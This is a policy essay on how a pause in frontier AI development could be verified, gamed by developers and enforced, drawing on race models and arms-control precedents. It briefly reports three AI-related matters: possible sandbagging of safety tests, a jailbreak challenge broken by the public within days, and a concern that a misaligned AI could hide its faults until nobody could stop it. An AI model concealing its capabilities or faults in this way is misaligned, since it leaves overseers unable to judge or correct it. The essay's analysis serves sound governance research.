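Inspectors who visit a data center can count its chips, compare the number with purchase records, and put seals on the network cables. Meters can track the site's electricity use, which should fall sharply and stay low if a company shuts down half its chips for a pause. If the company switches those chips to serving customers instead, electricity use may not change, and inspectors will have to rely on other evidence.

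Inspectors first need to find the data centers. They can spot the largest in satellite images by their cooling equipment and power lines, but most of the world's AI compute is at smaller sites, which look like many other industrial buildings. Records from chipmakers and cloud companies would help inspectors find these, but would not include smuggled chips.

| Check | What it could confirm | What is not ready |
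|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | That a company's staff and records show no forbidden training | Full access to records and employees; permission to report to rivals; any evaluators in Chinese companies |
| Chip monitoring | What declared chips have been doing | Secure recording on existing chips; a reliable way to recognize reinforcement learning |
| Data-center inspection | That declared sites have the stated chips and have shut down the agreed share | A complete list of sites; an agreement that lets foreign inspectors in |
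| National intelligence | That an undeclared project exists, if analysts are lucky | Evidence that governments can show to one another |

The checks are most useful in combination, because a cheat that evades one may not evade the others. If evaluators, chip monitors and meters each had a 50 percent chance of catching a forbidden run, and their errors were independent, at least one would catch it about 88 percent of the time. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because all three can miss the same undeclared site.

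A short pause by Anthropic and OpenAI alone would be the easiest to verify. METR already works with both, and they rent nearly all their chips, so the cloud companies have separate records of what each one uses. Google, which competes with both, holds some of those records and would have to let an auditor handle them. A pause that included Chinese developers would start with none of these advantages. The United States and China would first have to agree on who could enter whose data centers, and each would have to decide how much to let the other learn.

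## Would developers sprint or hide progress before a pause begins?

Developers keep working while negotiators agree on a pause, collect signatures or wait for a trigger. If the pause will freeze everyone's position, each developer gains by being further ahead when it starts. If the pause depends on how close a rival is, each developer gains by influencing how close the rival looks.

### Who would sprint, hide or boast

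| What starts the restraint | Leader's incentive | Follower's incentive |
|---|---|---|
| A date announced in advance, when positions freeze | Extend its lead before the date | Catch up before the date, and buy chips for afterward |
| A small gap, after which both stop | To keep going, look further ahead; to lock in its lead, look less far ahead | To keep going, look further behind; to stop the leader, look closer |
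| The follower nears AGI, and the leader must stop and help it (assist clause) | Make the follower look far from AGI | Look close to AGI |
| A clear lead, during which the leader holds back (lead clause) | Look less far ahead | Look further behind |
| A model fails a safety test | Delay the test, or do badly on it if it measures dangerous abilities | The same for its own models, while hoping the leader's fail |

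The same follower might therefore boast about its progress under one agreement and hide it under another. Under Anthropic's lead clause, a rival gains by seeming weak, because Anthropic must hold back only while there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Hiding is also easier than boasting, because a developer can hide a strong model by not releasing it, but outsiders will eventually ask to test a model it boasts about.

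Developers will rush to do different things depending on what the agreement limits. Leicht distinguishes limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a developer must meet before continuing, and limits on the speed of progress. Developers who expect a limit on chip purchases have reason to stockpile chips, while those who expect a speed limit have reason to finish a big jump before measurement starts. Leicht thinks input limits are fairly easy to game.

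If the trigger is based on pretraining loss, a follower that has improved through reinforcement learning can also look weaker than it is without intending to. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) still think a limit on loss would be harder to game than a requirement to argue that a model is safe, because it uses a concrete number. They would welcome such a limit, though they prefer other ways of pacing.

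### Six months' notice

Suppose the leader's progress stands at 100 and the follower's at 96, measured in months of work at normal speed. Both learn six months in advance that a six-month pause is coming. The leader moves staff and chips over from other work and speeds up by half. The follower has fewer to spare and speeds up by a quarter.

| Rule | Leader and follower when the pause starts | Gap | Leader after one year |
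|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | – | 112 |
| Pause starts at once | 100 and 96 | 4 | 106 |
| Pause starts in six months | 109 and 103.5 | 5.5 | 109 |
| Pause starts in six months, but members must return to their level on the day of the announcement | 100 and 96 | 4 | 100 |

With six months' notice, the six-month pause delays the leader by only three months, because the leader has already done three months of extra work. The follower is also further behind than before. If the extra staff came from safety teams, the developers would start the pause with more powerful models that they understood less well.

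The earlier baseline doesn't fully remove the reason to sprint, because developers would set aside the new models but remember how they had built them. If half of the leader's normal progress during the notice period came from better methods, it could quickly return to 103 once the pause ended.

A lead matters during a pause because the competition will resume. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader's chance of winning if both states pause is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. If σ is 1, a leader that increases its lead from 1 to 2 before the pause raises its chance of winning from 73 to 88 percent. Going from 2 to 3 adds seven percentage points. A follower that starts 1 behind and catches up raises its chance from 27 to 50 percent, so it may have the strongest reason to sprint. Neither side gains if both sprint equally fast, because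 the lead stays the same.

An expected pause also puts developers that are already being careful at a disadvantage. Anthropic has delayed its next training run until January at the earliest. If a pause began on 1 January, Anthropic would be unable to start that run, while a rival that had not delayed would keep any models it had trained in the meantime.

However, pausing only training runs may not hold developers in their current positions. Lifland estimates that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Developers could use such a pause to prepare for the next sprint.

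### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The project then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

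A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Enmity and maximum capability | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
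|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know how capable it is can't tell whether cutting corners would help, whereas a team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks. When all teams know each other's capability, the danger comes from close races. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 has to lower its safety to 0.3, because otherwise the second team could beat it by taking no precautions. That leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. A leader ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

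Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the risk is 60 percent even in complete ignorance and about 67 percent in the other two cases.

This result is awkward for a parity trigger, which depends on developers learning that the race has become close. They have no time to act on that news if the pause starts immediately, but a 60-day waiting period gives them two months in which cutting corners looks most worthwhile. The teams in the model can't agree to pause, however, so the result is a reason for caution about the waiting period but doesn't show that the gap between developers should stay secret.

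### Does the warning hold up?

Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when enmity is low and skill matters little. Public information can then be safer than private information, as in the last row of the table.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model it is only more likely to win, and a number called decisiveness determines how much a small lead helps. When information is public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information.

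Their historical example is the Manhattan Project, which the United States pursued partly because it feared that Germany was ahead. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Not knowing that a rival is weak can start a race as well as calm one.

People disagree most about whether AI is a decisive race. The 2013 warning applies if a month's lead in self-improving AI settles the outcome, but if luck, customers and later discoveries also matter, developers are safer knowing how far along everyone is.

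A close race isn't always the most dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize earlier work by Stafford and others, which found that a larger gap raises the risk between bitter rivals and lowers it between milder ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. So a trigger based only on the size of the gap might miss a desperate laggard.

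A shared danger may not stop a sprint either. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors deploy AI early however large the catastrophe would be, just as they would if there were no risk. This contradicts the stag-hunt models, in which a large enough catastrophe makes a joint pause attractive, so the prediction depends heavily on each model's assumptions.

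*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes more precisely how far a sprint would go. In its model, two firms develop a technology until they stop for good, and only further development creates risk. Even if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both continue until the risk of disaster in the next month exceeds the percentage that another month's work would add to a firm's profits if its rival stood still. If another month would add 3 percent to profits, they keep going when the risk is 2 percent and stop when it is 4 percent.

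If two developers learn of each other's stops only after a delay, they may go further. In some outcomes with a very long delay, neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Both eventually stop if the delay is short, but each would prefer to stop second.

The effect of transparency depends on how much rivals trust each other. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic that never stops. Both race until disaster if trust is low, while two rational firms almost always stop if it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, both may stop at once or both may race to disaster. Small improvements in monitoring can then make things worse, because they make it less risky to wait for the other firm to stop first. Only much faster monitoring gets both to stop immediately again. A modest reporting rule between suspicious rivals could therefore backfire.

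### How people have behaved before other rules

The closest precedent for a conditional pause is also a clear case of a sprint. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union stopped too. The United States then carried out 37 tests in Nevada between mid-September and 30 October. Many were tiny safety experiments, but the country tested 77 times that year, up from 32 in 1957. The Soviet Union kept testing until 3 November.

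Chinese companies have repeatedly bought American chips when they expected export controls to tighten. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about $1 billion of Nvidia's A800 chips for delivery that year and $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. In October the US government published a ban on the A800, due to take effect after 30 days. Six days later it told Nvidia that the ban applied immediately, so the company could no longer deliver the remaining orders without a license.

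The same thing happened with the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the new rules. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025, according to The Information. In April the U.S. government began to require a license. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month and took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for chips and supplies it could no longer use. The sudden rule kept most of the orders from becoming a stockpile. DeepSeek's success that winter had also raised Chinese demand for chips, so not all of the orders were for stockpiling.

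The Netherlands gave buyers months of warning before it restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines. It announced the restrictions in March 2023, but they took effect in September, and the manufacturer ASML had licenses to ship some machines until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter to 46 percent in the third. ASML said it was largely filling old orders, but the delay still gave it time to fill them.

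Evidence from environmental rules is weaker. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn predicted that owners of coal and oil would extract them faster if they expected climate policy to reduce future sales, an effect called the green paradox. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf tested the idea on a 1990 American law that limited sulfur pollution from power plants starting in 1995. Between those years, coal prices fell, as the theory predicts. But the researchers found only some indication that power plants burned more coal, and none that the plants switched to dirtier coal.

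A 2018 modeling study by Bauer and colleagues found that expecting strict climate policy would lower emissions before the policy began, because investors would stop building coal plants that they might soon have to close. Expecting a long AI pause could have a similar effect. A developer that already owns its chips has reason to use them more heavily before the pause, but it might not build a new data center that would then stand half idle.

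A rule triggered by closeness can also provoke the harm it is meant to prevent. American law restricts logging near the nests of the endangered red-cockaded woodpecker. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found that North Carolina landowners near woodpecker colonies were more likely to cut their forests, and to cut the trees younger, before the birds could move in.

### The models that companies haven't released

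AI companies already have strong models that the public can't use, including three at Anthropic, according to 机器之心. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic release some models to selected partners first and slow the release of others.

No trigger exists, so the gap isn't evidence that developers are hiding progress to avoid one. Anthropic halted its general releases to prevent misuse, and Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment". Anyone worried about safety would accept these reasons for keeping a model back. But keeping models back would also make it easy for a developer to hide progress if it wanted to, because nobody would find a delayed release suspicious.

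A longer delay also allows a larger secret lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead equal to the delay multiplied by the difference between full speed and the agreed pace. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and models stay hidden for six months, the firm can be three months ahead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough, while at high risk they can sustain it however long the delay is.

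OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently disclosed more. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were more urgent, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. Twelve days later, Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" with Anthropic's figures. A developer that discloses its figures may therefore get its rival's in return. But both companies were near the front and had progress to show investors. A developer that was behind, or that faced a pause if its figures were too good, might have kept them to itself.

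### Four remedies and what they cost

A retroactive baseline removes most of the reward for sprinting. Negotiators would choose a date from before the talks became public and require members to go back to the models they had then. Companies may have to withdraw models that customers already depend on, and will ask for compensation. The date also favors whoever was doing well at the time. Kyoto's 1990 baseline gave Russia a large surplus of emission rights, because its industry had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed. A baseline also needs reliable records of what each developer had on that date.

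Starting a pause on a random date would stop developers from timing a training run to finish the day before. English auctioneers in the seventeenth century ended bidding when a candle went out for a similar reason, so that nobody could wait for the last moment. If a pause had a one-in-six chance of starting each month, a three-month training run would have only a 58 percent chance of finishing before it. But the pause would also have an 11 percent chance of not starting within a year. Developers would have to keep racing until it started, and they couldn't plan an orderly shutdown.

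Early reporting duties provide the records that a baseline needs and make it harder to hide progress. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold, so a reporting duty should cover capability too. Reports would also have to be frequent, and Leicht doubts that quarterly ones will be enough in 2027. The main risk is that secrets may leak, including the news that two rivals are level. An evaluator could limit this risk by announcing only whether the trigger had been met, and the pause could start with that announcement.

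Rewards can persuade a follower to disclose its progress even when it expects disclosure itself to hurt it. The first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess to the US Justice Department can avoid prosecution, which gives every member a reason to hurry. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If being first is very valuable, this works only when the gap between them is in a middle range. The leader gives up part of its advantage, and the shared knowledge may help the follower in the next race. A reward for being close would also encourage followers to exaggerate their progress, so the leader should reward only progress that evaluators have confirmed.

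Such rewards matter more for states than for companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research showing that states seen as weak tend to arm secretly before negotiations to get better terms, and that states may hide their strength even when this makes war more likely. China could have the same reason to quietly build up computing power before talks on a pause. METR could record Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models on an agreed date, but no outside evaluator could yet do the same at a Chinese developer.

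## How would a pause respond to a breach, and how would it end?

A pause can survive cheating if the other members detect it, agree that it happened and stop it before the cheating member reaches a dangerous or decisive capability. The time that member would need to reach it is called the breakout time. Suppose the breakout time is 90 days, and the other members need 60 days to detect a breach, 30 to rule on it and 30 to respond. They would complete their response on day 120, 30 days after the cheating member had reached the capability.

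A faster ruling wouldn't be enough, because even if the members responded as soon as they detected the breach and held the hearing afterward, they would finish on day 90, with no margin.

Detection times also vary. Suppose detection takes 60 days on average, and the chance of discovery is the same on every day the breach continues. If ruling and responding take another 60 days, the members must detect the breach within 30 days, and they have a 39 percent chance of doing so. To have a 95 percent chance of stopping the cheat, they would need a breakout time of about 240 days.

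### Setting the limit by the time it leaves

*AI breakout time*, a post published on LessWrong in September 2026, proposes setting the limit of a pause low enough that a skilled, well-funded team starting from permitted models would still need a fixed minimum time to reach a dangerous level. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal similarly aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. Most proposals for a pause instead set the limit just below a level that is dangerous in itself.

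A higher capability limit leaves less time to respond to a breach. A party that cheats has less progress left to make, and it makes that progress faster because better models speed up the development of their successors. Suppose going from 60 to 80 percent of the way to a dangerous capability takes 12 months and, because progress accelerates, the last 20 percent takes six. Raising the limit from 60 to 80 percent would then cut the time available from 18 months to six.

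| Permitted level | Breakout time | Margin if members need four months to detect, rule and respond |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 months | 14 months |
| 80% | 6 months | 2 months |
| 90% | About 2.5 months | None; the response is six weeks late |

A negotiator who assumed steady progress would expect 12 months at the 80 percent level and six at the 90 percent level, and would think both were safe.

The post's author wants an estimated breakout time of at least two to three years, because the estimate could easily be wrong. If the estimate were three years, the actual time might be one year, which would still give slow institutions time to act, but if the estimate were one year, the actual time might be only four months. But the author thinks AI is only one to two years from full recursive self-improvement at the current pace. The pause would therefore have to begin by destroying some existing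 models, including GPT-6.

Destroying the closed models can't push anyone back further than the best open-weight model, which can't be withdrawn once released. The author put open-weight models six to eight months behind the leaders, and Raschka later put the best one only about three months behind. Destroying the closed models might therefore provide only a few months of the two to three years, and the rest would have to come from limits on chips, which slow a cheater down from any starting point.

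If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge could also lower the limit and order the destruction of previously legal models. This would keep the breakout time from shrinking, but companies would be reluctant to build a business on a model they might have to delete.

Breakout time can shrink even if nobody leaks anything. If a country's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold each year, it has about six times as many after a two-year pause. If more chips shortened the work in proportion, a job that would have taken 90 days at the start could then take as little as two weeks, though the need for researchers and experiments would probably slow it somewhat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's proposal for a halt, acknowledges that letting AI chips continue to exist might leave too little time to stop a cheat.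 Without the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI's researchers chose to allow the chips so that people could keep using existing AI.

### When is it worth keeping the promise?

A pause is a repeated game because its members decide every month whether to honor it. A member that cheats gains until the others react, then loses the benefits of the pause.

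Suppose a member gets a monthly payoff of R while everyone honors the deal, T while it cheats unnoticed, and P once everyone is racing again. A payoff next month is worth δ times as much to it as the same payoff this month. If the others take k months to detect the cheating and react, honoring the deal is worthwhile as long as δᵏ is at least (T − R) / (T − P).

In the earlier example of five developers and a prize for taking the lead, a member got 6 when all five paused, 18 when it secretly continued and 0 when everyone raced. If those are monthly payoffs, δᵏ must be at least 12/18, or about 0.67, for a member to honor the deal. A member with a δ of 0.9 honors it if the others would react within three months (0.9³ is 0.73) but cheats if they would take four (0.9⁴ is 0.66). With a δ of 0.95, it honors the deal if they would react within seven months.

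Impatient investors or an approaching election can lower δ. Doubts about whether the pause will last can also lower it, and can therefore help to end the pause. A member that sees a 10 percent chance each month that the pause will collapse for some other reason has a δ of at most 0.9, however patient it is.

The incentive to comply weakens gradually as detection takes longer, until the delay reaches the breakout time. Beyond that point, the threat to resume racing no longer deters cheating, because the cheat will have already won or caused a disaster by the time it is detected.

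### Who rules on a breach?

Arms control has often dealt with suspected breaches far too slowly for an AI pause. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, the treaty had no body that could rule on the dispute, and the United States left five years later. Even when such a body exists, a ruling can take years. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found traces of uranium at an undeclared Iranian site in 2019, but the agency's board didn't declare Iran in breach of its obligations until June 2025.

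MIRI's draft treaty, the appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has a much shorter timetable. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, an Executive Council can call for an inspection, and the government must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council decided quickly, inspectors could arrive within about a week of the complaint.

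But the council can order an inspection only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the MIRI researchers borrowed much of their procedure, avoids this by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Still, no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because accusing another government is a serious step.

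Under an AI pause, a technical body could have a few days to decide whether a training run had exceeded the limit, and governments would then decide how to respond. The accused would have no vote on the first decision. Developers could accept this more easily than states could, by leaving that decision to the independent arbitrator in Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement.

### Should one breach free every member?

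If any breach ends the pause for everyone, each member knows that it will lose the whole agreement if it cheats. But this rule also makes the pause fragile. If each of eight members has a 5 percent chance of breaching in a given year, the pause has a 34 percent chance of ending within a year and a 71 percent chance of ending within three.

The response could also do more harm than the breach. If a developer with 3 percent of the group's compute exceeds the limit and this frees OpenAI and Google DeepMind to resume, their resumption adds much more danger than the small developer's breach did.

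Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach of a treaty between two countries lets the other country suspend or end it. If a treaty has more members, the others can agree unanimously to end it or to exclude the offender. Any one of them can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every member's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, and a pause on frontier AI would probably qualify if the offender was a leading power.

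Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, if a country outside the limits built warships that threatened a member, that member could build more in the same category after telling the others how many and why. The others could then expand in proportion. An AI pause could likewise let members move up to the level a cheat had reached, but no further. This would remove the cheat's advantage without ending the pause, but it would also bring everyone closer to danger, and members could use a series of small breaches to raise the limit.

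### Penalties short of resuming

The threat to resume development isn't always believable, because the honest members would lose the benefits of the pause too. A member that expects the others to overlook a small violation has little reason to stop cheating.

To deter cheating, a smaller penalty must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of being caught. In the five-developer example, cheating earns an extra 12 a month, or 48 over four months. If the chance of being caught is 50 percent, the penalty must exceed 96, which is what a member would get from 16 months of pausing.

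Few governments could collect that much from the United States or China. Even North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions in force since 2006. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* treats nuclear arms control as a good model for thresholds, verification and crisis channels but a doubtful one for enforcement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing can deter even countries that don't join. That argument is more convincing for a country that imports its chips than for the United States and China, which would lead the coalition.

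Members could instead put the penalty in place before anybody cheats. The options in MIRI's draft include switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. These would cut the response time from 30 days to almost nothing. However, a false accusation or a hacker could shut down services that millions of people use, and smuggled chips wouldn't have the switches.

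The draft also allows members to use force, from cyber sabotage to strikes on data centers, as a last resort. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and the council reviews the attack afterward. Other members promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to keep that promise after a strike on its own territory.

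### Snapback: the Iran deal

Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The other parties worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto the return of sanctions in the UN Security Council. The negotiators therefore included a snapback, a clause that quickly restores earlier penalties or freedoms after a breach.

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a party with a complaint first had to go through up to 35 days of talks, or longer if everyone agreed to extend them. It could then notify the Security Council. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto helped the accuser. Inspectors could also have to wait up to 24 days for access to a suspicious site. Together these steps could take about 89 days, well within the one-year breakout time.

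The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger the snapback in 2020. Thirteen of the council's 15 members objected, most of them arguing that a country that had left could no longer use the deal's procedures, and the sanctions didn't return. By then Iran was exceeding the deal's limits, and it later enriched uranium to 60 percent, above the permitted 3.67 percent.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Iran, Russia and China called their return invalid, and Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, refused to recognize them. The three countries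 argued that the Europeans had skipped required steps in the dispute procedure and had broken the deal themselves by not delivering the promised economic benefits.

The Europeans also had little time for more talks, because their right to trigger the snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

An AI pause could copy the reversed vote. If the United States relaxed its chip controls in return for a Chinese pause, the controls could return automatically 30 days after a complaint unless both governments agreed otherwise. But China would keep the chips already delivered. In the earlier example of a two-year pause, it would then have three times as much computing power as it would have had under the controls.

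Making the freedom to train snap back in the same way would be riskier. A developer that accused a rival would regain its own freedom to train, whereas Iran's accusers gained no right to build bombs. Any member tired of the pause could end it with a weak accusation. The technical body should therefore have to find a breach before training can resume, and a member that is itself in breach shouldn't be able to complain.

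### Withdrawal: how North Korea left

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave if, in its own judgment, "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. The member must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons.

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), many members still don't recognize the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. No other member has used the withdrawal clause.

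A pause could close this loophole by requiring a member that cancels its notice to serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave. It could also borrow from a 2009 Security Council resolution, which encouraged countries that sell nuclear equipment to reserve the right to take it back if the buyer leaves the treaty. Chip sellers could reserve the same right, though a country preparing to race would be unlikely to let them take the chips back.

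The AI drafts differ on how long the notice should be. Finke recommends four months, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to match the members and is starting to build a data center. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when construction began would be free to resume when it finished. But an outsider that already had a data center could catch up sooner.

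Under MIRI's draft, leaving takes 12 months, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The country remains subject to the use of force after it leaves. Finke wants members to be able to leave before an outsider overtakes them, while MIRI's researchers want time to disarm a departing country. This is hard to enforce, because a country that has decided to race has no reason to give up its chips unless the others can already switch them off.

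Neither recommendation covers what happens if one leader gives notice and the other hesitates. If China waited a month before giving its own notice, it would have to stay paused for a month after the United States resumed. A pause could solve this by letting one leader's notice count for both. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 went further, since one member's notice ended it for everyone. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired two years later. Japan had been designing the *Yamato*, one of the two heaviest battleships in history, since 1934, and began building it ten months after the treaty expired.

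A pause with no notice period favors whoever prepares in secret. The suspension of nuclear tests that began in 1958 was informal. At the end of 1959 the United States declared itself free to resume but promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would test again, and did so within two days. It carried out more than 50 tests by early November, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States responded with small underground tests in September but didn't begin a large atmospheric series until the following April.

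| Draft | How long it lasts | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement, 2025 | Unlimited, with a review every three years | 12 months' notice; the leaver gives up its AI chips |
| Finke's recommendation, 2026 | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Four months' notice, after extraordinary events |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | Not specified | Not specified |
| Plan A, 2026 | Until about 2040, or longer if alignment remains unsolved | No set notice; if the deal collapses, computing power built since it began is destroyed |

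Scholefield and colleagues recommend no terms for leaving their Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Finke points out that under the Vienna Convention, members generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. A government that discovered this during negotiations might refuse to sign.

### Sunset: the end of New START

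A sunset clause ends an agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it. New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years, and in 2021 the two countries extended it by the maximum five years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

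A fixed term makes a pause easier to sign because a government that fears being trapped knows when its commitment will end. It also lets governments leave without accusing a rival. But the term can end when relations are bad and the original danger is as great as ever.

Cheating also becomes more attractive as the end of the pause approaches. If the members need 120 days to detect, rule on and answer a breach, they can't punish one that begins in the last 120 days. A member that expects the others to cheat in that period has reason to start earlier. Members could reduce this problem by deciding on renewal a year in advance and agreeing that penalties would continue after the end date.

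Members released from an AI pause could resume with far more chips and better methods than they had when they stopped. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, said in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if the plan's deal broke down, developers would race with perhaps 10 to 100 times more computing power than they would otherwise have had. By contrast, when New START expired, the United States and Russia had about as many missiles as the day before, and building more takes years.

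Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates a larger increase. Under the plan, total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, or about 10,000-fold in all. The extra compute could help with safety research, but a collapse of the deal would set off a much faster intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Kokotajlo proposes making the growth reversible. The United States might build its new data centers in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without bloodshed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of his co-authors on the plan, also defends building more compute, as long as the two countries prepare to control it if the deal fails.

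Destroying new compute would work only if both countries did it at about the same time. Otherwise, the country that acted second could use its chips for a few weeks after the other had destroyed its own. Limiting the number of new chips during the pause would be simpler and also protect the breakout time, but companies would lose the services those chips could have provided.

### When has a pause done its work?

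Finke found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed set conditions for ending the treaty once it had succeeded. An AI pause needs such conditions more than those treaties did, because its members give up something they expect to want back.

A period without serious AI accidents would be easy to check, but it would mostly show that the permitted models were safe. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an accident on purpose. A panel of experts could judge the risk of resuming, though governments might not accept its view of how much risk is tolerable.

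Technical tests are more precise but can mislead. Finke describes a case in which invited testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model without finding a way to get harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Kokotajlo has a more serious concern, that a misaligned AI which understood its situation might hide its faults until nobody could stop it.

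In the 2026 version of MIRI's proposal, possible conditions for ending the pause include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, internationally monitored development project. Some of these are hard to meet during the pause itself, because researchers would build their record on weaker models, and methods that work on those might fail on stronger ones.

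The voting rule may matter as much as the conditions. If lifting the pause requires consensus, the most cautious member can keep it going, and so can a country that is behind and wants protection from the leader. If continuing the pause requires consensus, the least cautious member can end it. Finke would have a new organization propose the conditions within five years. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end, so a member that wanted to race could end the pause by refusing both the conditions and the extension. He suggests a chosen group of members could decide instead, which would prevent this if no single country had a veto.

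Finke also favors raising the limit in steps instead of removing it, so that members have time to study each new generation of models. But each step shortens the breakout time. In the example above, members that need four months to stop a cheat can safely allow models 80 percent of the way to a dangerous capability. Before they raise the limit to 90 percent, they have to learn to stop a cheat in less than two and a half months.
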